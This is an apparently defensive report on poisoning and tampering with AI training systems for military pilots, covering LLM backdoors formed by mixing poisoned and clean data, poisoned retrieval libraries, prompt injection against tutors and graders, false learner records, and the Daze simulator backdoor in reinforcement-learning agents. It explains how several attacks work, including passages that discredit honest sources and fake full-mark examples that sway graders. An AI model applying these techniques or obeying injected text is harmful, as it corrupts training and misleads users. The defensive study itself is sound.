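Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a contractor's batch can create a backdoor once someone mixes it with clean data, even if a test model fine-tuned on that batch alone did not misbehave.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no effect, so extra repetition was not the cause.

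The result does not depend on hidden signals in numbers. The team fine-tuned the model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and the model gave an obsolete name from an 1838 book. The model then adopted a nineteenth-century manner in 8.1% of its general answers to Michael. The figure rose to 71.9% when the team added 20,000 answers to other users, all giving bird names still in use. A small image classifier behaved similarly.

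The explanation is that the poison contains two clues that always occur together, the task (listing numbers) and the trigger (the name). Fine-tuning on the poison alone ties the German to the task, so nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the strength of the planted behaviour in conversations that contain the trigger:

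**L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))**

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q their similarity, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent resistance to tying the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The team picked a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task added, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, L stays at about 3%.

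For the squadron, the poison might be a contractor's routine quiz answers, all headed with one unit's name and written by a model that tends to recommend reckless tactics. A test model fine-tuned on these answers alone would debrief fights sensibly. If ordinary quiz answers from other units were added, the recklessness could appear in that one unit's debriefs. This scenario extrapolates from experiments that used two small language models and data the team had constructed, and some of the conditions were narrow. Replacing all the clean number lists with general examples removed the effect, although replacing half of them only weakened it. With enough poison, one of the two models learned the German backdoor without any clean data, which the formula doesn't explain.

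### Screening the data

Screening looks for harmful records before model training begins. It relies on the records containing something that identifies them as harmful, which is a fair assumption for crude attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested a word-frequency filter and an AI judge on a published attack that inserts a nonsense word, and both caught every poisoned example.

Against their own attack, neither caught more than 6% of the poison, even when the judge knew the method and the target. Both wrongly flagged clean data at about the same rate. Having another model rewrite every answer, a defence that *Be Kind, Rewrite* also proposes, reduced GPT-4.1's preference for Ronald Reagan only from 80% to 60%. Some bias survived each of the 11 data-level defences, though a classifier built from samples of the poison stopped the bias for one of the four targets. Hu and colleagues' poison was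 also hard to filter, because much of it read like normal technical writing.

Park and colleagues filtered their documents for quality. AI reviewers scored a sample of passages for usefulness and clarity, a smaller model extended the scores to the rest, and the team dropped the bottom 15%. A clear, well-organised passage of false doctrine would probably still score well.

The results of Clarke and colleagues suggest screening the combined dataset as well as each delivery. The researchers also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before combining the data, but they haven't tested this.

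### Robust model training

Another approach is to assume that some bad records will get through and to change model training to limit their influence. The simplest version replaces an average with a median. If instructors give a manoeuvre 95 marks of 2 and an attacker adds five marks of 5, the average rises to 2.15 but the median stays at 2.

The assumption that honest records outnumber poisoned ones has to hold in every part of the data, not just overall. Of the squadron's 21 long shots, 11 are poisoned, so the median of the 21 is 5. That is worse than the average of 3.1, even though 99% of the archive is honest. An attacker needs the fewest records in rare situations, which are often the ones that matter in air combat. Giving unusual records less weight would not solve this, because the ten honest long shots are unusual too.

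Stronger methods have also failed. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect a model, but Cinà and colleagues cite successful poisoning of models built with it. Clarke and colleagues got mixed results from changing the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's settings after each batch of examples. With a simpler optimiser, the German backdoor never appeared, but in the bird experiment the model still adopted the nineteenth-century manner, which was no longer confined to Michael.

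### Inspecting the finished model

Standard ability tests missed Hu and colleagues' backdoor, so an inspector has to look for poison specifically. The easiest method is to question the model. When Draganov and colleagues did this with models that had a constant bias, an AI judge flagged them as suspicious every time. However, it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time, and it did much worse when the bias depended on a trigger.

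Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to make a model repeat fragments of its poisoned training data, then searches them for recurring phrases that might be triggers. It requires no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. The scanner depends on the model memorising the poisoned data and repeating it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples related to the backdoor.

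Other methods examine the model's weights without running it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without learning from examples of poisoned models. The models were small by current standards, and Khilar also reports ways to defeat the method. Some rival methods need a collection of models already known to be clean or poisoned, which a squadron with one tutor wouldn't have. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes one that scored 0.72 even with such a collection, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

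All this work is aimed at finding triggers, but a tutor that misstates a missile's range to everybody has no trigger to find. A weapons officer could find that fault by taking a list of critical figures and asking the tutor about each one in several ways. For Khilar's kind of inspection, the squadron would also need access to the model's settings, which a company that sells its model only as an online service may refuse to give.

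### Retraining

If inspection finds something, or nobody trusts the result, the squadron can keep training the model on clean data and hope that the poison's effect fades. Souly and colleagues saw this happen slowly with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the backdoor remained at full strength through every later training stage.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* concludes that nobody knows how to remove a learned backdoor effectively from a deployed model, which may be too pessimistic. *Compositional Threat Analysis* agrees that ordinary safety fine-tuning is unreliable, but cites a specialised technique that improved removal when the trigger was unknown. The technique disturbs a model's internal signals to provoke bad behaviour, then corrects that behaviour. Even so, an owner who never knew the trigger cannot directly confirm that it has stopped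 working.

Starting again is more certain to work, if the owner knows which data to leave out. This is realistic for the scoring model, because the archive is small and staff could go back to the last version they trust, if they kept signed copies. Starting the tutor again from the same base model would bring back any poison in that model.

### Whether a closed dataset solves the problem

A closed, curated military dataset keeps out documents that strangers plant on the web, and it can be small enough for people to read in full. At a minute each, reviewing Park and colleagues' 255,000 examples would take 4,250 hours, or about two years for one person, which is feasible for a defence ministry. Reviewers would catch many mistakes and crude tampering, but probably not Draganov and colleagues' poison, which looked innocent to the team that made it, though nobody formally tested human reviewers.

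Closing the dataset doesn't clean the base model, whose makers probably collected much of its training text from the web. Closing it also gives each record more influence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes backdoors in reward models, which score another model's answers and are the well-studied systems most similar to an automatic grader. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning less than about 5% of a reward model's data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every request. Poisoning 5% of a web-sized dataset would be very hard, but 5% of the squadron's archive is only 50 flights.

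The people who could add 50 flights are the squadron's own staff and suppliers. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes an attack by an outside supplier who contributes a small part of the fine-tuning data and controls nothing else. Souly and colleagues note that adversaries could also infiltrate the contractors who write such data, but say researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than web poisoning. Secrecy may help an insider because fewer people are allowed to check the work.

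Trainees are also a source of data if the scorer keeps learning from new flights. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations with the public, picked up offensive statements from its users. A scorer's training data could be corrupted even without a spy, because pilots who found a manoeuvre that the scorer overrated would use it more often. Without fresh human grades, the next version could then learn from the earlier version's mistake.

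Captured sensor data is even harder to protect from poisoning, because the enemy helps to produce it. Ramirez and colleagues describe an attack on spam filters that needs no access to the dataset. The attacker sends innocent-looking email from a blacklisted address, the filter's owner correctly labels it as mail from a spammer, and the filter learns to associate innocent words with spam. An air force that expects others to record its exercises could do something similar by always turning away late, or never using its best manoeuvre. The recordings would be genuine and the analysts' labels accurate, but an AI opponent built from them would copy the behaviour the enemy chose to show. Analysts could use engineering estimates of the enemy jet to detect performance beyond what the aircraft can do, but not to detect that its pilots were holding something back.

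## Tampering with a tutor already in use

The squadron's tutor looks up passages before it answers, so an attacker can mislead it through those passages without changing the model. Inspecting the model's settings would not reveal this kind of tampering.

### One question and four ways in

Suppose a pilot asks the tutor from how far away they can fire at an approaching jet. A program called a retriever converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done this for every passage in the library, so it can pick the five or ten passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The tutor's software combines these passages with its standing instructions and some notes from the pilot's learner record, and sends everything to the language model as one long text. The model writes an answer, the pilot rates it, and the software logs the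 exchange.

False material can enter this process in four places:

- **The library.** Someone plants a passage that gives the missile's range as 36 kilometres instead of 30.
- **A document's hidden text.** A genuine-looking bulletin contains a sentence addressed to the model, telling it to praise early shots.
- **The learner record.** False results make the tutor choose the wrong next lesson.
- **The ratings.** If the squadron uses ratings to improve the model, a pilot can reward false answers.

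*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) groups planted documents with planted memories because both can keep affecting answers in later sessions. A single false passage could mislead every pilot who asks about that missile until somebody removes the passage.

### Planted passages

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) started this line of research with *PoisonedRAG*. They reasoned that a planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and must then lead the model to the false answer. They wrote each text in two parts, one to meet each requirement. With five planted texts per question in a library of 2,681,468 passages, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

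That figure overstates the danger to a system that also retrieves honest passages. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that such tests often retrieved five passages after planting five, so the model might have seen nothing else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced a harder test with only one planted text per question. To discredit the honest passages, the planted text asserts that many outdated sources give the wrong answer and that the latest data confirms a different one. That claim would be believable in a military library, where new manuals do replace old ones.

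Korn tested 921 questions on four designs that all used the same language model, planting one passage per question among 2.68 million. The table gives the share of questions that each design answered correctly before the planting and with the attacker's falsehood afterwards.

| How the system uses its library | Plain false passage | Passage that discredits the others |
|---|---|---|
| One search, ten passages, one answer | 30.7% | 81.9% |
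| The model runs its own searches | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Ten copies of the model debate, with one passage each | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| The model works through about 2,600 passages on the topic | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Plain false passages were less effective partly because most of the designs retrieved them only about 61.5% of the time. They can also reasonably represent honest mistakes, such as an outdated manual that nobody deleted. The debating design has respectable results in the table, but Korn's version gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when the library was clean. The design that read 2,600 passages did best, though Korn could not tell whether it reasoned better or just read more text that had not been tampered with.

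Adding accurate text seems to make these attacks less successful. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) repeated Zou and colleagues' attack on the same set of questions. Extra passages containing the correct answers cut the attack's success rate from 62% to 11%. The attack that discredits other sources remained more effective, with its success rate falling from 88% to 50%.

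A library's protection seems to depend more on how often it repeats the truth about a given question than on its total size. This is a problem for a well-kept military library, which may state a missile's range in only one table. Small libraries are also vulnerable because a planted text competes with few other documents. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), the retriever selected a single false rule, added to a collection of about 60, for roughly 85% of prompts. A thesis on building rules, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), cites a reproduction of Zou and colleagues' attack in which the attack became less effective as the library grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand.

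The squadron could repeat the range in several approved documents, but staff would then have to update every copy whenever the figure changed. Any copy they missed would be the kind of outdated source that the attacker warns about in the passage.

### Filtering, approving and citing the library

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined filters that inspect passages before the model reads them. They found that many of the near-perfect results reported for these filters depend on a quirk of the test attacks. Zou and colleagues' software puts the target question, word for word, at the start of each planted text, which makes the text easier for the filters to catch. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, the retriever still selected 93% of the planted texts, but the share that one leading filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

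Filters also block clean passages. The same filter blocked about 10% of them in Kumar and Sahaym's main tests and added half a second to each question on an ordinary desktop processor. A method that checks for contradictions between passages blocked 42% of the clean ones and took over seven seconds per question. For the squadron, a false alarm could remove the only genuine page on the missile. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 did not report how often the filter, as deployed, blocked clean passages.

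If an organisation controls who can add documents, it does not have to guess from their wording which ones are malicious. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand among others, advises organisations to take data from authoritative sources. It also recommends that whoever revises a document sign the revision, and that organisations keep a permanent log of changes. The guidance does not estimate how many attacks these measures would stop. Their main drawback is the staff time required, though they also delay the addition of new intelligence to the tutor. Approval also offers little protection against a trusted insider, whom Zou and colleagues name as one route into a private library.

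Staff who keep old versions of the library can restore it in minutes after an attack, but pilots who learned the wrong range will still remember it. If the tutor logs which passages it used in each answer, and which versions, the squadron can find and retrain those pilots.

Requiring the tutor to cite its passages has some measured benefit, though against unsupported claims rather than tampering. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming tutor that retrieves only material approved by instructors. A separate model splits each draft answer into claims and checks whether a retrieved passage supports each one. If more than 20% of the claims lack support, the tutor rewrites the answer once and, if that fails, gives general guidance instead. On 600 test questions, 4.9% of the tutor's claims were unsupported, and removing the checker nearly doubled that rate. A stricter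 limit of 10% made the tutor reject too many acceptable answers.

However, the checker compares the answer only with the library. If a planted passage gives the missile's range as 36 kilometres, an answer of 36 kilometres counts as fully supported. Hossain and colleagues did not test planted documents. A visible citation could still help, because a pilot who reads it might question a missile range taken from a squadron newsletter.

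An independent reference would be a better check. *CyberBOT* (2025) describes a tutor that compares its answers with a separate formal map of cybersecurity concepts. More than 100 graduate students at Arizona State University used it. The squadron could check its tutor's answers against the weapons officer's list of critical figures in the same way, if the list stayed outside the library. Someone would have to maintain the list, and it could protect only the figures on it.

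### Instructions hidden in documents

An instruction planted in a document can affect anything the model does while that document is in its input, whereas a planted fact affects answers on only one subject. Planting such instructions is called indirect prompt injection, which *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines as getting a language model to follow instructions embedded in outside material that it reads during normal work. It is possible because many applications combine the developer's instructions and the outside material into a single text, with no reliable way to separate them.

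The easiest defence is to treat retrieved text as data. The software puts markers around the passages and tells the model beforehand that nothing between them is an instruction. There is some evidence that it matters whether the warning comes before or after the text. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, studied attacks on automatic graders and measured attention, roughly the weight a model gives to each part of its input. In one small model, announcing the boundary before the untrusted text cut attention to the injected instruction by 54.5%, compared with 28% and 32% for warnings placed after it.

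Software can also block suspicious messages. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compared filters on 369 attacks and 111 honest questions, all synthetic. Maiorano's own filter missed 46% of the attacks, blocked no honest questions and took 2.5 milliseconds. Meta's Prompt Guard missed 38% of the attacks and blocked 3.6% of honest questions. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails missed no attacks, but it blocked 16% of honest questions and took about 1.5 seconds. Students may well give up on a tutor that refuses that many of their questions.

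The attackers in that comparison were students typing requests for full solutions. Maiorano excluded attacks that hide instructions in documents, partly because educational tutors usually retrieve from curated collections. That assumption is reasonable for a school but risky for a squadron if a foreign intelligence service wants to get into its library.

Even a perfect detector of hidden instructions would miss a planted fact such as "The missile reaches 36 kilometres", because it contains no instruction. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of text planted in the long-term memory of AI agents, ChatGPT recognised 85% of the planted texts that contained orders but only 6% of those that described something.

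### Persuading the grader

A grader has to read what trainees write, so trainees can attack it by including text addressed to it in their answers. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested this with 30 questions, 100 real student answers to each, and five language models as graders. The added text raised the mark in 56.9% of attempts on average. The attackers knew nothing about the questions, the marking scheme or the model, and used the same text throughout.

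The most effective method added 32 invented examples of marked answers, all with full marks, without giving the grader any instructions. The grader followed the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the other two methods more than 90% of the time but remained vulnerable to this one.

A warning in the grader's instructions changed marks for honest answers by less than 1%, but the attacks still worked more than 30% of the time on most of the models. A separate guard model did better, limiting the success rate of the invented examples to between 15% and 23%, depending on the grader. These rates hold only if every answer the guard catches gets its proper mark, which in practice requires an instructor to read it.

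*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, with a grader that rejected over 90% of adversarial answers. In that experiment the attack text replaced the student's whole answer, so an attack succeeded only if the grader passed a submission that contained no answer. Li, Filippov and colleagues added their text to real answers and counted any increase in the mark. A trainee who knows half the material would also be adding attack text to a real answer.

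Checking a grader's average accuracy may not expose tampering. In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed attacks that change chosen marks while keeping overall accuracy close to normal, and the attacks succeeded against graders built on open models. They also cite earlier work in which adding adjectives and adverbs to wrong answers fooled older graders without making human markers suspicious.

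These attacks work only on a grader that reads language. A pilot cannot use words to change the closure rate that the refuelling simulator EARL records. Grading is more exposed when the work is a written plan, like the ones staff college students gave to their AI opponent. A student who cheats this way only wants a good mark, but does the same harm to training integrity as a spy would.

### How a tutor estimates what a pilot knows

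Adaptive tutors usually choose the next lesson by knowledge tracing, which keeps a running estimate of whether the learner has mastered each skill. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, describe the classic version, which uses four probabilities:

- *L*, that the learner already has the skill
- *T*, that they pick it up during one exercise
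- *S*, that they slip and fail despite having it
- *G*, that they guess and pass without it

After a pass, the program first revises its estimate in light of the result:

**K = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G)**

After a fail, it uses the chances of failing instead:

**K = L·S / (L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G))**

It then allows for learning during the exercise, so the new estimate is **K + (1 − K)T**.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the tutor starts with a 40% estimate that a pilot can defend against a missile, and that T and S are 10% and G is 20%. If the pilot passes a drill, K = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and allowing for learning raises the estimate to 77.5%. A second pass raises it to about 95% and a third to 99%. If the pilot had failed all three drills instead, the estimate would have fallen to 17%, then 12%, and stayed at about 12%.

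An attacker who changes three fails to passes raises the tutor's estimate that a pilot has mastered missile defence from 12% to 99%. If the tutor treats anything above 95% as mastery, it skips the remaining lessons on the subject. A squadron that certifies pilots on the same estimate would certify one who had failed every drill. The attacker could also change passes to fails, which would waste simulator time on skills the pilot already has.

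One more correctly recorded failure would cut the estimate from 99% to 92%, below the pass mark. But the tutor has stopped setting that drill, so it may never record one. Occasional retests of skills marked as mastered would fix this, though they would take up some simulator time for pilots who really have mastered them.

### What experiments show about false records

Few experiments have tested attacks on knowledge tracing, and the example above is based on arithmetic rather than a trial with a working tutor. An older paper, *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing via Adversarial Training* (2021), used deliberately altered inputs to make a model more robust. Liu and colleagues came closer to an attack by altering training data to imitate students who cheat the software. The data came from two mathematics tutors, one with 1,709 students and the other with 59.

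Imitating random guessing, by changing correct answers to wrong ones, did the most damage. It caused an average drop of 15.2% in a standard measure of how well the models distinguished future right answers from wrong ones, across tests with 5%, 25% or 50% of the data corrupted. Imitating students who click through hints to get the answer caused a drop of only 1.8%, and imitating systematic trial and error had almost no effect.

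The small effects are only partly reassuring. Liu and colleagues warn that a tutor may overestimate the skills of students who abuse hints, even though the measure of accuracy barely changes. Mastery estimates and recommended lessons are what matter to the squadron, and the researchers left the effect on those to future work.

Research on AI assistants that keep notes about their users offers a rough comparison. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes documents that plant false notes when an assistant reads them. In one set-up, where the assistant managed its own memory, this worked almost every time on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while a simpler attack worked less than 5% of the time. The false notes did the most harm when a later request was about the same subject. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that in several settings planted memories still worked after five harmless interactions.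 Some earlier results look less reliable, as *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that a well-known attack, which planted its text over 95% of the time, had mostly been tested under idealised conditions.

The damage false records can do depends heavily on how much authority the system gives its records. *Membrane* (2026) tested a safety filter that consults a store of past cases. Even when an attacker wrote false cases directly into the store, harmful requests got through at most 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% normally, because the filter treated stored cases as background rather than as rulings. The formula used in knowledge tracing, by contrast, counts every recorded pass as a real pass.

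### Who may write to the record

The formula uses every record as if it were correct, so the squadron has to limit who can create one. Only the scoring program should add results. The language model that conducts the debrief should have read-only access, so that a hidden instruction in a document could not make it change them. Corrections should carry an instructor's name and leave the original visible. *AI Data Security* recommends strict access controls in general terms but does not measure their effect. Under these limits, an instructor who spots an obvious error may have to wait for someone else to fix it.

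These measures do not help if the scoring program itself is wrong. Instructors can check it by comparing a pilot's marks with the simulator recording, provided that the attacker has not altered both. The Partnership for Peace Consortium's toolkit for judging military AI includes structured feedback from instructors and trainees as a way of keeping people in charge. Such feedback may reveal a tutor that annoys people, but they are unlikely to complain about a few false passes.

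Random checks are also weak against a small attack. If instructors review 10% of results, the chance that they see at least one of three false ones is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. They would do better to focus on decisions with serious consequences, by watching the recordings behind each certification or flying a final test with the pilot. That takes much more instructor time per pilot, which the tutor was partly meant to save.

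### Ratings from trainees

Pilots' ratings of a tutor's answers are harmless if staff only read them, but they become a risk when engineers use them to train the model further. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and up and down votes, could make a model adopt false facts and repeat them to everyone. A language model's answers vary, so the user can draw out a false one and vote for it. Training on the votes then makes that answer more likely.

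This is a form of data poisoning that requires no access to the dataset. As with a scorer that keeps learning from new flights, it could happen without a spy if pilots voted for the debriefs that praised their long shots.

The American guidance says that user feedback needs the same security as other training data, and that staff should retest the model each time they add feedback. For a squadron with one tutor and a few dozen pilots, repeated testing may take more work than the ratings justify. The squadron could keep the ratings out of model training and have an instructor read the complaints.

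## Simulators that plant hidden behaviour in AI agents

The squadron's AI opponent learned to fight by practising in a simulator. If the supplier had tampered with that simulator, the opponent could have acquired a backdoor without anyone altering the squadron's recordings, documents or finished models.

### How an agent learns by trial and error

Engineers often build such opponents with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program, called an agent, receives a *state*, which describes its situation, such as the position and speed of both aircraft. It chooses an *action*, such as a turn. The simulator works out the next state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a neural network. Model training adjusts the policy to increase the total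 reward:

**total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …**

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The number γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward counts about 37% as much if it arrives 100 steps later.

The agent learns only from the consequences of its actions, because nobody tells it which action was right. Anyone who controls those consequences can therefore control what it learns.

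Agents that learn by trial and error make too many mistakes to train on real aircraft or robots. Even simple simulated robots typically need millions of steps to learn a task. Few users write their own simulators. Many robotics researchers use existing ones, such as MuJoCo and PyBullet, or rent computers that run them. These simulators receive an action and return the next state, and the user's own program computes the reward, because only the user knows what the agent is supposed to achieve.

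### Backdoors planted through rewards

Most early attacks on such agents worked by changing the rewards. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case from a US intelligence research programme. An agent had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. During part of its training, a trigger was visible and the agent was rewarded for stepping in lava instead. The trained agent walked to the green square on ordinary grids and into the lava when it saw the trigger. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) reports a similar result for a boxing video game, where an agent averaged 52.22 points over 100 normal games and −62.69 when the trigger was present.

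The behaviour of other vehicles can also be a trigger. Reese and colleagues trained a simulated vehicle to reach a target and avoid an obstacle, with a backdoor that made it chase the obstacle when other vehicles flanked or tailed it. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, BackdooRL, triggered by a sequence of moves by the agent's opponent. An enemy who had planted a similar backdoor in a combat drone could trigger it by flying in a particular way, without access to the drone's computer.

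A simulator's supplier usually could not plant these backdoors, because the supplier cannot change rewards that the user computes. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) also found that controlling an agent by changing how its environment responds to actions was much harder than doing so by changing its rewards, and sometimes impossible. However, the attacker in that paper wanted to dictate the agent's whole policy, whereas a backdoor only has to make the agent take one particular action at rare moments.

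### The Daze attack

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that a supplier can plant a backdoor without changing or even seeing the rewards. Their attack, Daze, puts the agent at a disadvantage when it ignores the trigger but not when it obeys.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the squadron's AI opponent earns 1 for winning a fight and 0 for losing, and that its best play from a certain position wins 60% of the time. The attacker wants it to turn hard left whenever it sees a particular formation, even though in a real fight that turn would cut its chance of winning to 40%. The tampered simulator occasionally shows the formation. If the agent turns left, the simulator cancels the turn and continues the fight as if the formation had never appeared, so the agent still has a 60% chance. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its commands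 with random ones for a while, and its chance falls to 35%.

The agent therefore learns to turn left when it sees the formation. The user's program computes every reward correctly from what happens in the simulator. The simulated physics is also correct, and the aircraft responds properly to each command it receives. The supplier has changed only which commands reach the aircraft, so a weapons engineer who checked missile ranges and turn rates would find nothing wrong.

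In an exercise without the tampering, the left turn has its real effect, and the opponent usually loses to pilots who use the formation.

Rathbun and colleagues call Daze the first backdoor attack on reinforcement learning that needs no access to rewards. SCAB, a 2025 attack listed by Yu and colleagues, also left rewards unchanged, but it relied on an opponent's moves in competitive games. Daze needs no opponent, and its designer doesn't have to know what task the user will set.

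### Why the attack works in theory

The mathematical argument rests on one assumption, which is that acting at random is never part of the best policy. More exactly, if a policy does no better than random choice in some state, another policy must exist that does better in every state and never sinks to that level. Rathbun and colleagues then prove two theorems:

1. Any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator always takes the attacker's action when the trigger is present.
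2. Any policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator is also optimal in the honest one, where the trigger never appears.

To see why the first theorem holds, let V be the most total reward an agent can expect from some state in the honest simulator. Let W be what it can expect if its next few actions are random and it then plays as well as possible. When the trigger appears, the agent's choice comes down to this:

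**obey: V  ignore: W, which is less than V**

The tampering cannot raise the agent's best total above V, because an agent in the honest simulator could also choose to act at random if that helped. An agent that always obeys the trigger gets V, so obeying is optimal. Ignoring the trigger leads to random actions, which by assumption are never part of the best policy.

The second theorem follows from the first. An optimal agent always obeys, so it never faces the random commands. All its other actions have the same consequences as in the unmodified simulator, so the best way to play is the same, and the backdoor does not reduce the agent's performance until somebody uses the trigger.

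The assumption can fail in some situations. For example, if two routes to a destination are equally long, choosing between them at random does no harm. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work in such cases, as long as the agent has some chance, however small, of reaching a state where random commands do hurt. The theorems also require that the trigger never occurs naturally, so that the agent can tell triggered situations from normal ones. If the trigger were a common formation, it would break that condition, and the opponent would play badly often enough for someone to notice. The theorems describe optimal policies, which real agents only approach, so the attack also had to be tested in experiments.

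### What the experiments found

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three MuJoCo tasks, four Atari games and two robot tasks of their own, Intersection and Waiter. The MuJoCo tasks were Half Cheetah, which has a running figure, Hopper, which has a one-legged figure, and Reacher, which has an arm. In Intersection, a wheeled robot must wait for another robot to cross before moving. In Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table.

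The table compares agents trained in the tampered simulator with agents trained in an untampered one. Scores are averaged over five rounds of model training, using runs without the trigger, and higher is better. All the figures come from simulation.

| Task | Share of steps with the trigger | Attacker's action taken when triggered | Normal score, tampered | Normal score, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
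| Half Cheetah | 1% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 1% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 1% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 1% | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 1% | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

The attack was reliable on every task. It also worked with two other learning algorithms, though less consistently. With one of them, the success rate in Breakout was 74.1% when the trigger appeared in 0.3% of steps and 90.1% when it appeared in 1%.

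Those percentages slightly understate the tampering because they leave out the steps with random commands. These made up another 2% of all steps in Half Cheetah, twice the share that contained the trigger, but only another 0.3% in Hopper.

Rathbun and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the MuJoCo agents saw no drop in normal performance. The tampered Half Cheetah agents scored about 6% less than those trained without tampering. Across all nine tasks, the tampered agents scored lower on five, including an 11% loss on Waiter. These gaps may be due to chance, since the tampered agents scored higher on the other four tasks and the Half Cheetah scores typically varied by about 100 points, roughly the size of the gap on that task. But the Waiter scores varied nearly five times as much with tampering as without, so some tampered agents may have been noticeably worse.

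A loss of 6% probably wouldn't reveal the attack. The researchers could measure it because they had agents trained in an untampered simulator for comparison, and a squadron with only the tampered simulator would have no such agents.

The MuJoCo trigger was also artificial. The researchers added a number to the state to indicate when the trigger was present, because they wanted to compare attacks rather than triggers. No real sensor would supply such a number. The Atari trigger, a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, was only a little more natural. The robot tasks are better evidence because their trigger was an object that a depth camera could see.

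Daze did much better on the MuJoCo tasks than two older attacks that could change rewards. One of them, TrojDRL, succeeded between 20.3% and 65.5% of the time, and the other, SleeperNets, never exceeded 7.5%. But both were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them for robots with continuously adjustable motors. On the Atari games, which do use a short list, SleeperNets succeeded every time, so an attacker who can change rewards may still have an advantage there.

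### From the simulator to real robots

The team then put policies from the tampered simulator into physical robots. The trigger was a foam plus sign hung from the ceiling. Without it, the Intersection robot waited for the other robot and crossed safely. When the sign was there, the Intersection robot began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. The Waiter robot normally carried its ball to the table, but with the sign in view it swung left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

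Rathbun and colleagues believe they were the first to make a reinforcement-learning backdoor cause harmful behaviour in a real robot. Their evidence consists of videos and speed recordings, and they report no success rate for the physical trials. They built the test room to match the simulator closely, with flat walls to hide background objects. The trials show that a backdoor can still work on real hardware, but not how often it would work in bad weather or with an unfamiliar sensor.

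### Why routine randomisation can hide tampering

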